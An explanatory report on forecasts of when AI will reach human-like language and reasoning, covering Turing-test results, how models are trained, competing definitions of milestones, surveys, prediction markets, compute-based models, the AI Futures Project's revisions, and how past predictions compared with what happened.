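# Will human-like language and reasoning in AI arrive sooner than expected, and what would show it?

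## What would count as human-like language and reasoning?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, such as answers, essays, computer code and mathematical proofs. These models, which include OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that come closest to using language and reasoning as people do. The idea that conversation is the test of a reasoning being is much older. Descartes argued in 1637 that no machine could give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed asking whether machines can hold a typed conversation as a person would, instead of whether they think. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, reads both men as treating intelligent conversation as a mark of genuine rationality.

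"Human-like" can mean two things here. A system has human-like performance if it does language and reasoning tasks as well as people do, however it came to do so. It has human-like learning if it learns to do them from about as much experience as a person needs. A system could have the first without the second, for example by passing Turing's test after learning from much more experience than a person needs.

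Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had interrogators exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then pick the person. Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, significantly more often than chance. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56 percent, about level with the people it competed against. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 percent, so the interrogators could tell a person from a weak machine. Both newer models reached these scores only when told to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without that instruction, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 percent and LLaMa to 38.

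That performance is human-like but fairly narrow. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. *Language Is Not All You Need*, by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026), separates formal linguistic competence, the implicit grasp of a language's rules, from functional competence, which combines language with logic, causal reasoning and an understanding of other people. Five minutes of chat tests formal competence heavily but requires little logic.

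The result is not evidence of human-like learning. According to *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026), young children hear at most a few thousand words a day, while the largest models train on as much text as the greatest public libraries hold. A precise comparison is hard, as *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) concedes, but the difference is orders of magnitude. There were traces of it in the games, where interrogators tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human for not knowing something that, as one of them put it, any AI should know.

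A model that has to learn something new can also show one of the two properties without the other. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and models set their own goals while learning an alchemy-themed task. GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B scored higher than people during the learning phase, but their scores dropped significantly on the test, while people's stayed roughly the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not follow this pattern. It scored below people while learning, and did much better on a reworded version of the task with the same structure. Stronger models have since replaced all of these.

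The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) observes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but cannot work as his video editor. He has long argued that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their use at work. He notes that people very quickly master video games they have never seen, while current AI does not.

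Some researchers apply a stricter standard than either of these and ask whether a model works the way a mind does. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, finds that models often perform impressively on language tasks while processing the content differently from people. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) makes a related point, that the models psychologists use to study reading predict the next word too well to resemble a human reader. Whether models work like minds matters more for a theory of the mind than for predicting dates, because forecasts are mostly about what systems will be able to do.

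### How developers make a language model

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its core is a neural network, a large set of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Rothschild notes that by 2024, high-performing models had billions of parameters and had been trained on trillions of tokens.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy", most of the probability should go to "dog". The training program then calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The program adjusts the parameters slightly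 to lower the loss, and repeats the procedure across the whole body of text. The network learns rules of grammar and facts about geography to the extent that they help it predict the next token, without a programmer entering them.

A network that has only been pretrained continues text, which is different from answering a question well. Developers therefore train it further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to a reward. Sometimes the reward reflects people's ratings of the answers. For reasoning, the important kind is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks which answers are right or which code passes its tests, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Because nobody has to write out a model solution, the system can in principle become better than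 the people who teach it. However, the method only works when there is a way to check the results. Patel notes that AI has reached or passed human level mostly on tasks with many ways to measure success, and that editing a video well offers few.

Developers normally freeze a model's parameters when they release it. The model can still pick up a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, the text a user gives it, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model shown three sentences in an invented code with their translations may well decode a fourth. This looks like the quick learning people do, and for some purposes it may be just as good. But it draws on everything the network absorbed in pretraining, and it doesn't change the parameters. An employee who learns on Monday how the boss likes things done still knows it on Tuesday, whereas a model loses what it learned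 once the examples are gone from its prompt, unless another program has saved notes and feeds them back in.

Even forecasters who expect rapid progress think deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, may have limits. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo was scornful of most talk about such limits but found two "especially plausible". They concern continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release, and data efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to reach a given level of ability.

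### Scaling up and growing up

The dominant approach to improving AI is to keep the basic design and use bigger networks, more data and more computation, which Tenenbaum calls "scaling up". Its supporters do not need a theory of how people think, because they expect reasoning and a working picture of the world to emerge from prediction and reward at sufficient scale. Tenenbaum thinks this bet is worth making, at least for anyone with a trillion dollars, but doubts that it is the best way to build a machine with truly human-like intelligence. He points out that young children and animals learn quickly and robustly without language, and that even a mouse finds its way around without learning from text.

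His alternative, "growing up", is one example of a data-efficient design, an architecture or training method meant to reach the same ability from much less data. It starts with a program that can build small models of a situation and work out what is probable within them, and it adds language afterwards. One such system judges from a picture whether a stack of blocks will fall. It reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, runs a rough physics simulation a few moments forward, and reports what happens. It needs no training examples of falling towers, and its answers closely match people's judgments. In a later version, a language model translates a verbal description of the blocks into code for the simulation, so the language model only has to interpret the description and the simulation does the reasoning.

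The evidence for this route is still thin compared with what scaling has produced. Tenenbaum himself says it is not nearly as far along, and human scientists wrote at least part of the code for the models of the world in his best demonstrations. A more conservative approach keeps the neural network but trains it on much less text. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* reports that a shared research task has already shown that models can learn robust generalisations about language from human-scale amounts of text. Success with this approach would mean human-like learning of language, which is much less than human-like learning of everything people do with language.

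The routes are also compatible. Tenenbaum's prototypes contain language models, and if large models become good enough at AI research, they could find the data-efficient design.

### Sooner than which forecast?

"Sooner than expected" has no meaning without a specific event and an expected date, and the wording of the event can change that date by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) put two similar-sounding questions to different groups of AI researchers. They asked some when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines would outperform people in every occupation. The combined forecasts gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. A machine that could do everything in 2080 would therefore arrive decades later than the first forecast but decades earlier than the second.

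Other widely used definitions come from forecasters and policy researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, collects many of them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on the automation of AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's current definition of its main milestone, the superhuman AI researcher.

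| Milestone | What has to happen | Wording follows |
|---|---|---|
| Passing as human in conversation | Interrogators who talk to a person and a machine at once cannot reliably pick out the person | Jones and Bergen |
| Learning Atari games quickly | A system beats novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | Grace and colleagues |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Systems can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, across a wide range of fields | Sarma and colleagues |
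| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
| Full automation of labor | For any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
| Automated coder | An AI system can replace the entire coding staff of a project that is building AGI | AI Futures Project |
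| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI | Lifland and colleagues |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | A system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
| Artificial superintelligence | At virtually all cognitive tasks, a system's lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional | AI Futures Project |

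None of these is exactly the same as human-like language and reasoning. Passing as human in a short chat is too easy. High-level machine intelligence requires more than language and reasoning, because "every task" includes physical work such as wiring a house, and the machine must also be cheaper than the worker. A system could reason as well as anyone alive and still miss that milestone because it couldn't do the physical work. Top-expert-dominating AI leaves out physical work but compares the machine with the best specialists, a standard most people would also fail.

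Nearly all the milestones also measure performance. The Atari task is the exception because it limits how long the system may practise, and Grace and colleagues included it among the tasks that would imply substantial progress in data efficiency. Top-expert-dominating AI, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, includes learning new skills as well as using old ones, but it sets no limit on how much data the system was trained on beforehand. A forecast about the superhuman AI researcher could be exactly right without showing whether any machine learns as people do.

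People who talk about AI "timelines" may mean different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six, from the first system with a particular ability to the point at which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Disagreements can shrink considerably when people forecast the same event. In a debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil put his median for full automation, a different milestone, at 2040. Both were also asked how likely it was that an explosion in AI ability would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20 percent and Kokotajlo said more than 50, and they agreed that this was not a huge difference (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

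Lifland and colleagues expect current methods to produce human-like AI within a few years, largely because AI now speeds up the research that improves it. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, has come to largely agree. Others think that present networks lack some method of learning that people have, and that human-like AI will stay far off until someone finds it. But if such a method is missing, a single discovery could supply it, and human-like AI could then arrive suddenly, with little warning from existing trends.

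A fourth answer is that the abilities will arrive quickly but take effect slowly. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it measurably changes society. They note that productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. They doubt that AI will take as long, since software spreads through existing networks. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

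## When do researchers and forecasters expect it?

Published forecasts for the milestones most similar to human-like language and reasoning range from 2027 to 2116. Some come from asking people what they expect, and others from extending a measured trend to a level the forecaster has chosen. Sarma and colleagues reviewed these methods in early 2026 and found that the dates had moved earlier under all of them, although individual forecasters sometimes moved theirs later.

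### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, which questions researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2022, their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2060 of high-level machine intelligence, the milestone that covers every task. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The date for full automation of labor moved further, from 2164 to 2116, but was still 69 years later than the date for tasks.

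That gap is hard to defend. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but Grace and colleagues asked when people could build such machines, which is a question about capability. Perhaps respondents picture something harder when they read "occupation" than when they read "task".

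Forecasts also depend on whether a survey names a year and asks for a probability or names a probability and asks for a year. The two forms should give the same answer, but the AI Futures Project points to huge differences between them in the 2023 survey, and takes this as a sign that most experts have not thought much about forecasting AGI. Sarma and colleagues say such effects can shift a date by 10 to 15 years even when the milestone stays the same. The move from 2060 to 2047 is about that large, but wording probably doesn't explain it, since AI Impacts asked essentially the same question both times.

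Sarma and colleagues knew of no newer survey on that scale. A more recent figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports what a standing panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. It used a demanding definition of AGI:

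- The system is on the market and can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that this system exists, and the year they would expect that agreement if it ever happens. The median expert gave 80 percent and 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 80 percent and 2047.

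It would be a mistake to read 2050 as the year of even odds. The figure leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel never agrees before 2100. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, and even odds some time between then and 2065. (This is only approximate, because the median probability and the median year may come from different people.)

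The panel's definition of AGI requires no physical work and allows the system to cost more than a person, so AGI should be easier to build than high-level machine intelligence, and a consistent forecaster would expect it sooner. Yet the panel's experts gave a later date than the researchers did in 2023, despite almost three more years of rapid progress. Some of the difference may come from the delay between a system's arrival and the panel's agreement that it has arrived. The rest suggests that who is asked, and how the question is worded, can affect forecasts as much as several years of news about AI.

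Sarma and colleagues also mention an older finding, based on limited data, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. The survey medians fit this pattern, since 2047 was 24 years away in 2023 and 2050 is 24 years away now. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are a reason to be wary of the medians.

### Forecasting platforms

On platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, many people predict the same event, and a scoring rule or a market rewards those who are right. The site combines their predictions into one forecast and updates it as they change their minds, which makes platforms much faster than surveys. Metaculus also has a good record on closed questions, in that events its users gave a 70 percent chance happened about 70 percent of the time.

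Forecasting platforms need terms that a referee can check, so Metaculus's question about the first general AI system requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a detailed model car from instructions, and score highly on set tests of knowledge and programming. In 2020 the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus was about 2070, and by early 2026 it was about 2033. As Sarma and colleagues point out, the platform's terms are less demanding than many definitions of AGI, which alone would make its dates earlier than those from surveys. The terms can also be stricter than they look, since a system that talked and reasoned exactly like a person would not count if it could not assemble the car.

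Forecasters and prediction markets that do well on short-term questions may not do as well at predicting when AGI will arrive. Few people want to tie up money for decades in a bet on AGI, and when few people bet, someone with a stake in AI companies can move the price. Even after months of structured debate in a tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the dangers of AI.

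### Models based on computing power

The oldest quantitative method compares computers with the brain. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations the brain performs per second and worked out when computers would match that speed. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil has predicted it for 2029 since 1999. Since 2001, Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

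In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated instead how much computation it would take to *train* a system like the brain. She then projected when a developer would have that much. She counted better algorithms as extra hardware, and forecasters call this combined measure effective compute. Her median estimate was about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

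Recent growth rates show why such models now give earlier dates. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year hardware provides 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms need only a third as much computation for the same result. Together these rates multiply to about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. At that rate, a forecaster who has underestimated the computation needed by a factor of a thousand is wrong by only three years. If algorithms stopped improving, the same mistake would put the forecast off by about five years. Genewein and colleagues do not give a date for AGI, and they warn that the rates are uncertain.

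Tom Davidson added a feedback loop to Cotra's approach. His model divides AI research into many tasks, and each task that is automated speeds up the rest. It estimates how much more effective compute is needed to automate all of the tasks than to automate a fifth of them. With his original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and with newer data the model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. GATE, a similar model from the research group Epoch AI, gives 2034.

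The forecast depends on the assumption that enough computation, with ordinary improvements in algorithms, will produce human-like language and reasoning. Someone who thinks present methods lack something essential has no reason to accept the date, even if the growth rates are accurate.

An even cruder method ignores the technology and extrapolates how much AI companies earn. In December 2025 the leading companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and that was growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, around the end of 2031 they would be earning $100 trillion a year, which is close to the output of the world economy. The AI Futures Project admits there is "something silly" about this method, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off, but still gives it some weight.

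### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates more often than most forecasters and explained the revisions in more detail. It became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median date of 2028 at the time. He had moved it to the end of 2029 by August and to December 2030 by January 2026, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

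In December 2025 the group published a new model that starts from an AI system's time horizon. This is the length of task the system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this figure for coding tasks. The forecasters extend its trend and guess how long the horizon must be for an automated coder. They then adjust for the possibility that growth in computing power and staff slows, and that AI speeds up its own development. They also allow for the possibility that the horizon grows faster than exponentially without any such speed-up, since a system that beats people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on its horizon. A second stage estimates how quickly the system gains research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. A system that matches the best human researchers at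 this counts as a superhuman AI researcher.

The new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, mostly because the forecasters had found errors in their own work and partly because of new evidence. They broke down a five-year difference for a closely related milestone. About two years came from a smaller estimated speed-up from AI before it can fully automate coding. The old model had ignored that further improvements get harder to find, and it also contained a bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, the computation that experiments need added about another, and new estimates of the time-horizon trend added a third. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, set his own forecast more than a year later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes and data shortages.

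By April 2026 the dates were moving earlier instead. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its measurements, and three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo now thought that the time horizon was doubling every four months, instead of the five and a half he had estimated before. He had also assumed that an automated coder would need to succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he cut this to one year. At a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier. The change was a judgment about what the measurements mean, and a reader who doesn't share it would expect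 a later date.

The August update changed the dates only slightly, but it changed the evidence used to set them. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had become unhappy with time horizons because nobody knows which length, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other ways of setting the date. One uses revenue, and the other, their favourite, uses coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1.

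In the simple version of this method, Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift is 2, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. Starting in August 2026, the result is May 2028.

The first number is the weakest of the three. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic employees gave an average estimate of 4 times as fast. With the other two numbers unchanged, a starting value of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and a value of 4 moves it to about September 2027. The forecasters found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates for the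 automated coder. Assuming development goes as fast as is technically possible, their overall medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

Less than three months later the forecasts moved again, by much more. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. In August he had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would match or beat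 top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

They checked the new date for the superhuman AI researcher against several simple models:

- A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty about its inputs.
- Workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up, extended exponentially, give mid-2028.
- Anthropic's figures for how many of its research tasks AI has automated, and how fully, give late 2027.
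- The speed-up of software research for each point a model gains on Epoch's index of AI ability gives December 2027 if those self-reports are accurate. It gives July 2027 if AI automated nothing meaningful a year ago.
- A toy model by Davidson gives some time in 2027, provided that better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

They also went back to their main model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in these simulations was February 2027. It became later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, because that ruled out many of the fastest simulations.

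The close agreement of these dates is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's estimate and the automation figures both describe one company, Anthropic, and several of the models use the same reports from workers, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. If Anthropic's recent pace was a temporary burst, most of the dates would be too early. But several of the simple models leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, before working out why their own model had been so wrong.

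Other forecasters read the same news in broadly similar ways. Cotra (2026), whose 2020 model had a median of 2050, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that naively extrapolating the acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. Later that month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but not by as much. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He also thinks many people are only now changing forecasts they should have changed months earlier, since the companies had already described their internal pace.

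### Putting the dates side by side

The table lists the medians in the order the methods appeared above. Each median is the year by which the forecaster or group gives the event a 50% chance of happening. The two expert panel medians also assume that the event happens before 2100.

| Milestone | Method | Forecast made | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Survey of AI researchers | 2022 | 2060 |
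| High-level machine intelligence | Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | Survey of AI researchers | 2022 | 2164 |
| Full automation of labor | Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | 2116 |
| Panel agrees that AGI exists | Panel, AI experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| Panel agrees that AGI exists | Panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| AGI, on Metaculus's terms | Forecasting platform | 2020 | About 2070 |
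| AGI, on Metaculus's terms | Forecasting platform | Early 2026 | About 2033 |
| Transformative AI | Computation needed to train a brain-like system | 2020 | About 2050 |
| AGI | Computation plus automated research (Davidson) | 2023 | 2040 |
| Automated coder | Time horizons plus judgment | December 2025 | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| Automated coder | Time horizons plus judgment | April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
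| Automated coder | Time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, plus judgment | August 2026 | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Several models plus judgment | November 2026 | 2027 (all authors) |

The first and last dates in the table's last column are for different events, so they don't show that expert opinion has moved from 2060 to 2027. The 2060 date is for high-level machine intelligence, and the 2027 date is for a superhuman AI researcher, which needs no body and may be poor at most jobs. Someone who fully accepts the 2027 date could still expect high-level machine intelligence much later. Only forecasts of the same milestone made with the same method can show a change in opinion, and in every such pair in the table, the later forecast gives the earlier date.

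The forecasts also rest on different conditions, because the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, while a Metaculus user has to allow for laws, wars and pauses. A forecaster who expected a long international pause could agree with the project about the technology and still give a date ten years later.

A median also doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the automated coder were about two years apart. But Kokotajlo was 90 percent sure that it would come by April 2030, while Lifland was that sure only of its coming by October 2070. An automated coder arriving in 2045 would have counted heavily against Kokotajlo's forecast but been well within Lifland's range.

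The forecasts differ in age, which matters most for deciding what counts as "sooner than expected". The researchers who gave 2047 answered in 2023, before AI systems could do most of the work that persuaded forecasters to revise their dates in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most groups underestimated progress even over the past 18 months. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people in 2035 would be 12 years early by the 2023 survey, but the same researchers might not call it early if asked again today.

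## Have past forecasts been too slow or too fast?

In recent years, forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and written language. But they expected driverless cars and the automation of whole professions too soon, and the best-known predicted dates for human-level AI that have already passed were all too early.

### Mathematics came early

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley offered prizes for predicting how well AI would do on several standard tests, including MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. At the time, the best system scored 6.9 percent on MATH. The forecasters, professionals paid for accuracy, expected 12.7 percent by the end of June 2022 and more than 50 percent by June 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reports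 that the 2022 result was 50.3 percent, about the level they had expected three years later. On MMLU they expected 57.1 percent in 2022, and the result was about 68 percent.

Hypermind, the website the forecasters used, limited how wide a range they could give, which may have made them look more confident than they were. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record that faced no such limit. The score reached in 2022 was near the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026.

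Luck made the miss look larger, though. Minerva, the Google model that scored 50.3 percent, came out on the day the question closed, and the previous record was about 7 percent. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have been too optimistic by almost six percentage points.

Forecasts improved once people had seen the jump. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own predictions for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6 percent, fell at the 41st percentile of his range, which means his forecast was slightly too fast. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile, so that forecast was slightly too slow.

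The next surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In 2022 the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts when AI would win a gold medal. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* averages the forecasts for this outcome and for results on MATH, MMLU and a reading test. Superforecasters had given the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. A year later several AI systems got a perfect score at the Olympiad, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

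Researchers who build AI were no better at forecasting. In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, they gave AI even odds of winning the Putnam, an American undergraduate mathematics contest, by 2051, according to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* (2023). In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best student scored 90. The model did not sit the contest, but the ability came about 25 years before the forecast date.

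The misses in research mathematics are almost as large and matter more. In October 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave even odds that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that the hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems and had resisted proof for more than 160 years. *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the community behind the proof checker Lean announced its full confidence in the proof the next day. If a proof that a person and a model found together counts, it came 24 years before the survey's even-odds date.

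Researchers in the same survey also forecast a milestone that doesn't depend on how to share the credit. They gave even odds that AI would prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, by 2045. By August 2026, AI agents had found machine-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Planned Obsolescence considers a similar forecast met in spirit, with some doubt because the agents may not write well enough to produce the whole paper. The survey asked only about proving the theorems, so this milestone seems to have arrived about 19 years early.

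A more recent panel also underestimated this, but may still get credit for its caution. In 2025 its experts gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2030. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognises the solution. Clay waits at least two years after publication, and it took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only earlier case. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he put the chance for 2027 at only 2 percent because of this rule. If Clay takes as long again, the referee will have to score the 2030 question as a "no", even though the proof will be four years old by then.

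### Drivers, radiologists and general intelligence

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The deadline was 1985, so the prediction is already 41 years late. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after that deadline.

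Others have repeated Simon's error with later dates. In 1988 Hans Moravec forecast human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and it is now 16 years overdue. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023, but he also said he would be surprised if such an intelligence arrived after 2030, and he could still be right about that.

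Forecasts about driverless cars failed in a different way, because the technology was developed but did not come into wide use. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, but Tesla had none that year. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, but at the end of 2024 driverless cars still provided only about 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips. The panel's experts expect 7.3 percent in 2027, which would take a 27-fold increase in three years. Mayland expects 2.2 percent, because he thinks city-by-city regulation and the need to build the cars will slow growth.

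Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and the profession is still growing. American programmes offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress*. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had been talking only about reading images. That is a much narrower claim, since radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients.

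Researchers seem to have noticed that some jobs are harder to automate than they thought. Grace and colleagues found that researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 expected the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople to be automated later than those surveyed in 2016 did. They expected the work of AI researchers to be automated earlier.

### How fast was AI 2027?

Most of the late predictions above come from a single sentence in a book or a speech. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, which was at the fast end of serious forecasts, has many checkable numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They thought most of its descriptions of 2025 were on pace, including its description of AI agents that impress people but struggle to get widespread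 use.

They use a pace multiplier, where 1 means that something is moving as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI took six months, until October. Two divided by six gives a multiplier of about 0.33.

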